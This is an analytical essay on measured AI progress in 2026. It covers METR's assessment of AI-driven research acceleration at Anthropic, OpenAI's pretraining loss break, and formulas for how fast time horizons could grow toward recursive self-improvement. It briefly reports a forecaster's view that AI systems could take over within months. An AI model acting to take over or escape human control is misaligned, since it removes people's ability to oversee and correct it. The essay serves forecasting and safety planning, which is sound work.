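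But Opus 4.7 was weak evidence either way. Nine days was too little time for Mythos Preview to have helped much with Opus 4.7, which belonged to a cheaper and probably smaller class of models. It also scored lower than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's calculation of the frontier slope did not include it. Its score was evidence against a sudden speed-up across all new Anthropic models. But it did not show whether Mythos Preview was a lucky model or had jumped ahead because of its size, and it did not rule out a smaller change of slope.

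More data was available by November. METR estimated that Anthropic's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data quite well, but that a jump alone did not.

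Two conclusions that seemed obvious in April now look wrong: that progress had become four times as fast, and that Opus 4.7's return to the old line meant nothing had changed. A better answer took seven months, and in that time Anthropic made as much progress as would have taken more than 11 months at the old pace, even by dprkay's lower figure. People still disagree about how much of the gain was a jump, and outsiders can do little to resolve this because METR was not allowed to publish most of the data.

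### The break in OpenAI's loss

The sharpest break so far is in the pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a hinge (two straight lines that meet at a break point) to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

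Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later widened its estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how it fitted the trend. Even a fourfold change would be very large. But the break date came from the data, and the fit relies on a short record after the break.

A flat starting point also makes the ratio larger. Adding the fitted falls before and after the break gives an average of about 0.045 a year since 2022, roughly twice the old rate. The recent pace is three to four times that average. Both ratios come from the same data, but "seven times faster" is measured against the slow years, as if they were normal for OpenAI.

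gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that they were not normal. According to gw, it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied everything it had learned and used computing power that it had not been able to put to good use before. gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the explanation that any other has to beat, and thinks METR should have included it.

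If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up, which would make the event closer to a drawn-out jump than a lasting change of slope. If better methods or AI's own research are responsible, the fast decline could continue. Both explanations imply nearly the same losses while OpenAI is catching up, so more measurements from that period would not help much in telling them apart. Knowing how much compute each model took and when OpenAI trained it would be more useful.

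The chart might also be misleading. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord worries its shape comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, on a small sample of its own code. Measuring the loss on several other kinds of text would show whether the break appears there too.

Cotra also hoped that other companies would publish their losses, and Anthropic did so on 4 December. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits gw's explanation fairly well. It also suggests that OpenAI's recovery may not be the only cause, though a weak break in a second company's data is limited evidence.

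METR found no matching break at that time in either of two capability measures, Epoch's index and its own METR Capability Index (MCI), although it would expect a better text predictor to be more capable in at least some ways. In a research note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance to reason through a problem at length. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so a company could raise its scores by improving this skill while the loss stayed flat, and later lower the loss while the scores continued on trend. METR presents this as one possible explanation, and notes of this type get less review than its usual reports.

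Waiting for the capability indices to confirm the break in the loss could therefore be a mistake. If METR's explanation is right, the indices might never show a break, even though pretraining did speed up. A second measure is worth waiting for only if the same change should affect it, and it's best to decide whether it should before looking at the result.

### Slowdowns and false reassurance

An apparent slowdown can have the same three causes as an apparent acceleration: a model may do poorly by chance, a company may suffer a one-off setback, or the slope may really have fallen. If the doubling time in the example rose from 3.5 months to 7, it would again take seven models and nine months to confirm. Capability would rise by a factor of only about two and a half in that time, so noticing a slowdown late uses up much less warning time than noticing an acceleration late.

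OpenAI's loss was nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which looked very much like a plateau. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was more than a year ahead of GPT-4o at the old rate of progress, but later models returned to roughly the old level, so it looked like a fluke on the chart. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the new data as confirmation that pretraining had not reached its limit. One company had stopped getting better results from pretraining for a while, which is a one-off setback rather than a lasting change of slope for the whole field.

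People who were reassured by talk of a plateau were also watching the wrong measure. Todd notes that Epoch's faster trend began in early 2024, just as people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. Even if that was true of the pretraining loss, it was little help in predicting what the reasoning models that were about to arrive could do.

A test that finds no acceleration may have been unable to detect one. Epoch's negative result on WeirdML could mean that progress on unfamiliar tasks was steady, or that there was too little early data to reveal a break.

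The detection example shows that a negative result can be weak evidence against an acceleration. Suppose we have only four models from the first four and a half months, and their slope matches the old doubling time of seven months. With a scatter of half a doubling, two standard errors on the slope are about 0.30 doublings a month in either direction. The data are therefore compatible with no growth in capability, and also with a doubling time of 2.3 months, which is three times as fast as the old rate. An analyst could truthfully tell a regulator that there was "no significant acceleration" without having ruled out that threefold increase.

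## Whether measured acceleration is a sign of takeoff

An acceleration that survives every statistical test still needs an explanation. People who take one as a sign of takeoff usually rely on an argument like this:

1. AI progress has sped up.
2. AI's own work on AI research is the main cause.
3. The effect compounds, because faster progress produces better AI researchers, which speed up progress again.
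4. Takeoff has therefore begun or is near.

A trend can support the first premise but not the second, because many causes could produce the same acceleration. The arrival of reasoning models sped up the trend in 2024. A speed-up of the same size in 2026 could be the beginning of takeoff or another improvement in training methods, and the chart would look much the same at first.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

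The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a summary of the assessment, they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

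Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. It placed each of these models on the timeline at the date when most employees got access to it.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Most of the public evidence is Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI:

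| Estimate from the index | Speed-up | Months of old progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Range across analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 |

The range across analysis choices is wider than the statistical interval, and its lower end is close to no acceleration. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would inflate the 1.9, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies', which would make the comparison unfair.

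Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no change of pace since. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased internal models rule this out, and including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

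Anthropic's public risk report in August estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of less than two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

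METR gave several reasons why it could be wrong. The true speed-up could be lower because:

- the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to messier work;
- Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress;
- the old rate may have been unusually slow;
- causes other than AI may explain more of the change.

It could be higher if, for example, Anthropic is closer to automating its research than METR thought. METR also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

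The first premise is probably true for Anthropic on tasks of this kind. The index and the private indicator are consistent, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to tell METR in private that the speed-up was larger than it had told the public. The evidence is weaker for the industry as a whole, and nobody has measured the same change on work that is hard to grade.

### How much of it is AI's work

METR guessed that most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, is due to AI, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If the 80% refers to the added speed, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over the earlier rate, and without AI Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

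The trend alone could not show what caused the acceleration, so METR also checked whether training compute had started growing faster. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR "confidently" ruled that out as the cause. This removes the most obvious alternative explanation, but others remain, such as better training methods that people found without much help from AI.

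METR thinks such causes probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It judges that by October 2026, AI was the main reason progress was still fast. If so, the cause changed while the slope stayed about the same, and no analysis of the slope could have revealed the change.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because very few of the reasons for it are public. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable because a document explaining how AI doubled the pace of research would be useful to anyone trying to do the same.

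Even the full evidence didn't settle the matter. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and its team disagreed to some extent. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

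There are still two good reasons to take METR's judgment seriously. In May it had told Anthropic that the evidence in an earlier report was inadequate, so it doesn't simply agree with the company. And according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes their judgment more convincing than if the private data had confirmed what they already expected. Ryan Greenblatt, another close observer, had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

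### Eight times as much code

One piece of public evidence is Anthropic's report that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has estimated what the figure implies about the speed of research. His simplest model assumes that before AI, researchers spent half their time on code and half on everything else, such as reading, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. Research output is then

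*output = √(code × other work)*

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by √8, or 2.8.

The answer hardly changes if code and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other, because two effects nearly cancel out. If they are good substitutes, researchers move most of their time into coding, so part of the eightfold increase comes from extra hours rather than extra speed. If they are poor substitutes, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding far more productive to yield eight times as much code.

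The eightfold figure also counts against a strict bottleneck, in which every line of useful code requires a fixed amount of other work. Under such a bottleneck, even instant, free coding could only double the time available for that work, so it would make no sense to write more than twice as much code.

The research speed-up would be smaller if much of the code isn't worth writing. AI tends to use more lines for the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, programmers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4, and the research speed-up to 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and a speed-up of 1.6.

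Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with it. The estimate covers only the help that researchers get from coding agents, so including help with other work would raise it. It is unclear how much to discount for useless code, but Anthropic could largely settle this by measuring how much of the new code people could delete without losing anything.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

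Kwa estimates the pace of progress from how much AI speeds up researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards, asking how much AI must be speeding up researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress, and arrives at roughly ten times. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps.

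The first step separates the contribution of software, meaning better methods, from that of training compute. Suppose that, before AI helped much, effective compute doubled three times a year, with two doublings from better methods and one from more training compute. If the pace doubles to six doublings a year and training compute still provides only one, better methods must provide five, or 2.5 times as many as before. If the two had contributed equally at first, better methods would have to provide three times as many. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because both the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. This step assumes that index scores track effective compute and that AI speeds up progress only through better methods.

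In the second step, Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter about equally:

*pace of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)*

AI speeds up research labour but doesn't provide more chips. To make discoveries 2.5 times as fast with the same growth in experiment compute, labour has to speed up by 2.5², or about 6.3 times. Cotra's range of two to three times for discoveries therefore requires labour to speed up by four to nine times.

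The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. After six months at 2.5 times the old pace of discovery, researchers are working on problems they would otherwise have reached nine months later. If those problems take a quarter more effort (an illustrative figure), labour must rise by a further factor of 1.25², which takes the speed-up from 6.3 to just under 10.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain. The table shows how much the second step's answer depends on the assumptions, before allowing for harder ideas:

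| Change to the example | Speed-up of labour |
|---|---|
| None (progress doubles, all because of AI) | 6.3 times |
| Software and training compute had contributed equally | 9 times |
| AI causes 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up | 4.3 times |
| Progress speeds up only 1.4 times, all because of AI | 2.6 times |
| Labour matters half as much as experiment compute | 16 times |

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. A researcher with ten assistants would usually gain less, because ten people working together rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up through hiring, however many people it hired.

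Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models speed them up about twelve times, and Cotra finds it surprising that the two figures agree so well. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because reasonable assumptions give anything from 2.6 to 16. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 trial, the programmers whom AI slowed down thought it had made them about 20% faster. Today's models are far better and very likely do speed programmers up, but self-reports of the size of the effect may still be inaccurate.

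Kwa's figure provides a partial check. If labour speeds up 2.8 times, the pace of discovery rises by a factor of √2.8, or about 1.7, and overall progress in the example rises by about 45%. The eightfold code output, taken at face value, would therefore explain about half of the acceleration METR measured. With Rush's discounts, it would explain only about a fifth. The rest would have to come from AI's help with other research work, improvements in AI since the second quarter, or something other than AI.

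### A different picture at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate.

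Google's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google credited this to more compute and organisational investment. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index, which tied it with Claude Fable 5.1 and brought Google closer to the frontier than it had been since February. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that AI was speeding up Google's research.

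The company seemed to change its account within weeks. On 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities.

Both statements could be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort just to maintain the same pace. AI could be providing that extra effort, which would make it a major factor in the progress without making progress faster than before. More frequent releases don't show an acceleration either, since a company can divide the same progress into smaller steps. But the October report was based on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview, so the report should carry more weight until Google publishes newer measurements.

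The difference between the companies is harder to explain. Anthropic's researchers may have better internal models or use them more, or Google may measure progress differently. Anthropic's acceleration may also have less to do with AI than METR believes. A feedback loop that appears at only one of two leading companies with similar tools is somewhat weaker evidence of a general change in how AI research works.

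### Whether the effect compounds

Suppose, as the first two premises state, that AI has doubled the pace of progress and researchers work ten times as fast. What happens next depends on whether that speed-up keeps growing.

If AI's contribution stays at ten times, progress will gradually slow again because ideas get harder to find. If it grows just fast enough to make up for this, progress will continue at twice the old pace. Progress will keep accelerating only if AI's contribution grows faster than that. A steady line at 1.9 times the old slope therefore suggests that AI's contribution is rising, but it is not evidence of a runaway loop.

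Tom Davidson, co-author of the toy model in which AI researchers write papers, separates two conclusions that readers of METR's assessment might draw. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers it strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links:

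*more capable AI → more research labour → more total research effort → more capable AI*

The first link now seems much stronger to Davidson, because a moderate rise on the index brought a large rise in useful labour. The third link also seems slightly stronger, because some recent progress, for instance from reinforcement learning, came more easily than expected.

A bottleneck is most likely at the middle link, because experiments still need chips. Davidson argues that a doubling of progress from labour alone rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck objection, in which extra labour makes little difference unless compute grows as well. Such a doubling doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears later.

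This can be made concrete with the example of three doublings a year, by changing how well labour replaces experiment compute:

| How well labour replaces compute | Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Fastest possible progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly well (Cotra's assumption) | 6 times | no limit |
| Less well | 14 times | 3 times the old pace |
| Badly | impossible | 1.7 times the old pace |

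(The second row uses *4/(1/√labour + 1/√compute)²* for the pace of discovery, and the third uses *2/(1/labour + 1/compute)*. Compute stays on its old path throughout.)

The last row is still just consistent with METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. In that row, a tenfold speed-up of labour would raise overall progress by about 50%, and METR's interval begins at a factor of 1.5. The middle row fits METR's central estimate, and in that row the feedback loop would stop at three times the old pace. Today's data cannot distinguish that future from Cotra's version, which has no such limit.

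Davidson uses the doubling to rule out a strong bottleneck, but this inference holds only if AI labour caused the doubling. Someone already confident that compute is a strong bottleneck could accept the same measurements and conclude that most of the acceleration must have had another cause. The redacted evidence might settle which of them is right.

METR reports no sign of bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is important evidence because METR saw the internal data, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. Something other than compute or data could also limit progress. Davidson mentions algorithms that become available only at larger scales of training. If so, better methods would arrive no faster than the chips needed to discover them.

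Human judgment is another. METR understands that AI can't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it might soon. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate its jobs. That test is only loosely relevant, because writing about AI is quite different from training it, but both findings suggest that people still do work that the loop needs.

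The most direct test of compounding is whether the slope rises again while compute keeps to its earlier trend. Anthropic's index shows one change of pace since early 2024, followed by about a year of data. A second rise, again caused mainly by AI, would be much stronger evidence of compounding than the first. Cotra does not think it is safe to wait for a second rise, because simply extrapolating the compounding effect leads to superintelligence within a year.

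The data so far are better evidence that takeoff may be near than that it has begun. The change at Anthropic is about as large as the one in 2024, which didn't turn into a takeoff, but its probable cause makes it more worrying. Even without compounding, Davidson expects the full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. That would shrink three years of warning to 12 to 18 months, which Davidson doesn't think the world could handle either.

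## How much warning is left if growth turns superexponential

Davidson's two-to-three-fold speed-up and Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year start from much the same measurements. They differ mainly in whether each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. If it does, most of the warning time could disappear before anyone can measure the change.

### The formulas

If every doubling takes the same time *d*, then *n* doublings take

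*d × n*

If each doubling takes only a fraction *q* of the time the previous one took, they take

*d + dq + dq² + … = d(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)*

Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and *q* is 0.8, so that each doubling is 20% shorter than the last. The next three take 2.9, 2.3 and 1.8 months, so all four take 10.6 months, instead of the 14.4 they would take if the doubling time stayed constant. As *n* grows, *qⁿ* shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings would take only *d/(1 − q)*, which is 18 months here.

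The formula gives an infinite time horizon at 18 months, so it shouldn't be read as a prediction. It implies that the 20th doubling takes about a day and a half and the 30th about four hours, but no developer can train and test a new model in four hours. By the 30th doubling, the time horizon would exceed ten million years of work, and nobody has ever set or timed a task that long. The formula must fail before the 18 months are up, but we can't tell from it when.

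However, an AI system could have an infinite time horizon without having infinite capability. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model by the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes that AI systems will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, making their time horizon infinite. Under METR's formula, a system's horizon is also infinite if it succeeds more than half the time and its success rate no longer falls as tasks get longer (a β of zero). The curve on METR's chart could therefore turn vertical even if AI weren't speeding up AI research. The forecasters model the two causes separately, but readers can't distinguish them from the chart alone.

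### From 27 hours to a year of work

In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. From there, a work-month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 6.2. The formulas give these waiting times:

| Time horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 20% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
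| Work-month (167 hours) | 9.5 months | 8.7 months | 8.0 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 17 months | 13.5 months |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 34 months | 23 months | 16 months |
| Infinite | never | 36 months | 18 months |

All of these dates are for public models on METR's own kind of task.

The three curves reach a work-month within six weeks of each other, but their dates for a work-year are spread over almost nine months. They are hardest to tell apart at the beginning, when doing so would help most. After six months the horizons would be 86, 90 and 95 hours, and METR could not distinguish 86 from 95 with a margin of error like the one for Claude Opus 4.6.

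The fastest curve takes ten and a half months to get one full doubling ahead of the steady one. Its horizon is then about 410 hours, and it reaches a work-year only three months later. An analyst who saw the 410-hour horizon and still assumed a doubling time of 3.6 months would expect that to take eight months. Waiting for statistical proof doesn't solve the problem, because confirming even a sudden halving of the doubling time can take nine months.

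In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, considered whether the steepening of METR's time-horizon trend since 2024 was a sign of superexponential growth. He leaned against that reading because other benchmarks that nobody expected to be superexponential had sped up too, and because companies had just scaled up reinforcement learning. But he still thought it plausible that this was the uptick that theory predicts a year or two before horizons go to infinity.

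A fixed red line avoids the problem of identifying the curve. A line at 167 hours gives its signal at nearly the same date on all three, and nobody has to estimate a slope first. What the signal leaves open is how much time remains until the work-year:

| Red line | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 20% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 20 months left | 15 months left | 11 months left |
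| 167 hours | 13 months left | 8.6 months left | 5.5 months left |
| 500 hours | 7 months left | 4.4 months left | 2.5 months left |

A regulator who wants a year's notice of a work-year horizon would have to draw the line at about 200 hours on the steady curve, 77 hours on the middle one and 35 hours on the fastest. The lowest of these is barely above what public models can already do. If growth turned out to be steady, a line at 35 hours would give its signal nine months earlier than necessary. Since *q* is unknown, nine months of early precautions is probably acceptable to anyone who thinks a missed alarm is much worse than a false one.

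### What makes doublings get shorter

In the toy model of AI researchers writing papers, harder discoveries compete with a growing number of researchers. Economists often describe the balance with a number *r*: how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort spent so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the previous one. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, doubling the efficiency of the software also doubles the number of AI researchers, so

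*q = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2*

Progress slows when *r* is below 1 and accelerates when it is above 1. Above 1, gains in research ability outweigh the growing difficulty of the next improvement, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

In work published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimated that *r* was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At the median, each doubling would be about 11% shorter than the last. At the top of the range it would be 39% shorter, and at the bottom it would take almost three times as long as the last. They based the range on past growth in research inputs and software efficiency, adjusted for shortages of compute. They expected full automation to make software progress jump initially to 2 to 32 times its 2020–2024 pace, and gave about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating after that.

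The AI Futures Model approaches the question through research taste, which means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI does all the coding, chips limit how many experiments a company can run, so further gains have to come from running better ones. The forecasters estimate the ratio between successive doublings from three quantities:

- how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than a typical researcher does;
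- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows;
- how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

In December 2025, the forecasters' middle estimates had each doubling taking 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved. Doublings got shorter in 38% of their simulations. In 17%, they shortened at least as fast as in their earlier model for *AI 2027*, where each doubling took roughly 0.7 times as long as the one before. More chips and better coding would make progress faster than in these simulations.

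Two serious attempts to answer nearly the same question gave results on opposite sides of the dividing line, about 60% and 38%. Neither result can be used directly in the table of waiting times, because one is based on doublings of software efficiency and the other on doublings of how much AI speeds up research. Still, their disagreement shows roughly how little anyone knew about *q*.

Forecasts can depend heavily on whether time horizons grow superexponentially. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa explains that the single setting for this in the AI Futures Model could move the predicted date for the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to determine the right setting.

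Kwa's own model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and deliberately leaves out superexponential horizons and full automation. In it, AI can only approach doing all of the research, and people remain the bottleneck on the rest. Even so, the median simulation reached 99% automation in 2032, and in most simulations AI software became at least a thousand times as efficient by 2035. The dates depended most on how quickly software improvements get harder and how slowly capability turns into automation. If the model is right, superexponential growth affects when extremely powerful AI arrives much more than whether it arrives.

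### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures forecasters shortened their timelines several times during the year, at first because of the measured rate of progress. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using for software, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one.

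By August the forecasters wanted a measure that depended less on the shape of the horizon curve, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that this factor was 2, that it would be 20 for an Automated Coder, and that its excess over 1 was doubling every five months. At that rate, the excess would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The forecasters' overall medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

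In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive assumptions, they had given this speedup less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make human AI researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

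Their methods do not all depend on superexponential growth:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much of Anthropic's research is automated | late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of staff estimates of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |

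The February date is the weakest of these. To get it, the forecasters kept only the few simulations that had predicted unusually rapid automation. If METR was wrong about how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, the forecasters kept the wrong simulations. When they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

The straight-line extrapolation is more informative because it assumes no further acceleration and still gives a date in 2027. Most of the shortened warning time comes from AI's current level and rate of improvement. This matches the table of waiting times, where the choice of curve hardly affects the first eight or nine months.

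Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He notes that small changes in acceleration can shift the dates dramatically, and argues that a plan is bad if it fails on either the short or the long timeline. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who in 2018 expected a slow takeoff, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. These forecasters disagree less than they used to, but many are reacting to the same METR assessment, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

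### Reasons to expect slower growth

METR's early finding that an exponential fitted its data better than a hyperbola rules out only an extreme kind of superexponential growth. In a simple hyperbola, the horizon is inversely proportional to the time left before some final date, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and *q* is exactly one half. Growth with a *q* of 0.9 or 0.8 looks far more like an exponential. The data also ended in March 2025, before AI could have contributed much to its own development.

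The longer record is better evidence. Rein told AXRP that the easiest tasks GPT-2 could do in 2019 take people a few seconds. Going from three seconds to 27 hours takes about 15 doublings, which happened over seven years and nine months. If each doubling had been 20% shorter than the last and the next one took 3.6 months, those 15 doublings would have taken 41 years. If each had been 10% shorter, they would have taken more than 11 years. So neither of the faster curves can describe the whole record, and either would have to have started recently.

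The total would fit either a steady trend, with each doubling taking about 6% less time than the last, or two straight lines with a break in 2024. The calculation is rough because METR has changed its tasks, but 6% is a reasonable middle case. At that rate, the time horizon would reach a work-month in nine months and a work-year in 19 months.

Limits on compute will eventually stop doublings from getting shorter, but the amount of warning depends on how soon they do. Suppose doublings get 20% shorter each time until they reach 1.8 months, half the current figure, and then stay there. The horizon no longer becomes infinite at a finite date, but it still reaches a work-year after 14.6 months instead of 13.5, so the limit adds only about one month of warning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks at Anthropic over the next year,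 which is most of the time available on the faster curves.

Slow experiments and training runs could matter more because they are already a constraint. A better training method can't speed up research until a company has trained a model with it. Lifland and colleagues added this delay to their model in August, which lowered its estimate of the chance of very fast takeoffs. If each doubling took at least three months, the work-year horizon would be 19 months away even on the fastest curve. But companies can also improve a model after its main training run, so the delay does not set a strict minimum on doubling time.

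The most promising argument for slower growth is that research taste may be hard to train. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where reinforcement learning is hard to apply, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The feedback loop in the AI Futures Model depends on a skill close to this one. If taste improves slowly while coding improves quickly, the time horizon on METR's chart could keep rising fast without AI becoming much better at deciding what to try next.

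Data from inside the companies support the same conclusion, but less strongly than they first appear to. Naam calculates that the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario, which assumed superexponential growth, were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times as long as Google's. Those ratios are only about three times the corresponding ratios for extrapolations of METR's chart, a difference of less than two doublings. Most of the gap comes from the difference between benchmarks and real work, and would exist whatever growth curve was assumed.

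Growth might even slow down. With a *q* of 1.2, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, and the same formula puts a work-month 11 months away and a work-year 38 months away. Compared with steady doubling, the slow case adds about 15 months to the wait for a work-year and the fast case removes nine. This unevenness matters for planning because institutions may already need the nine months they would lose in the fast case.

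### Warning time against response time

The horizon keeps growing while people measure it, argue about it and decide what to do:

| Response | Time taken | Growth, steady doubling | Growth, doublings 20% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR measures a model's time horizon | at least 1–2 weeks | up to 10% in two weeks | up to 10% in two weeks |
| METR investigates a company from inside | 11 weeks | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold |
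| Anthropic's longest gap between risk reports | 6 months | 3-fold | 3.5-fold |
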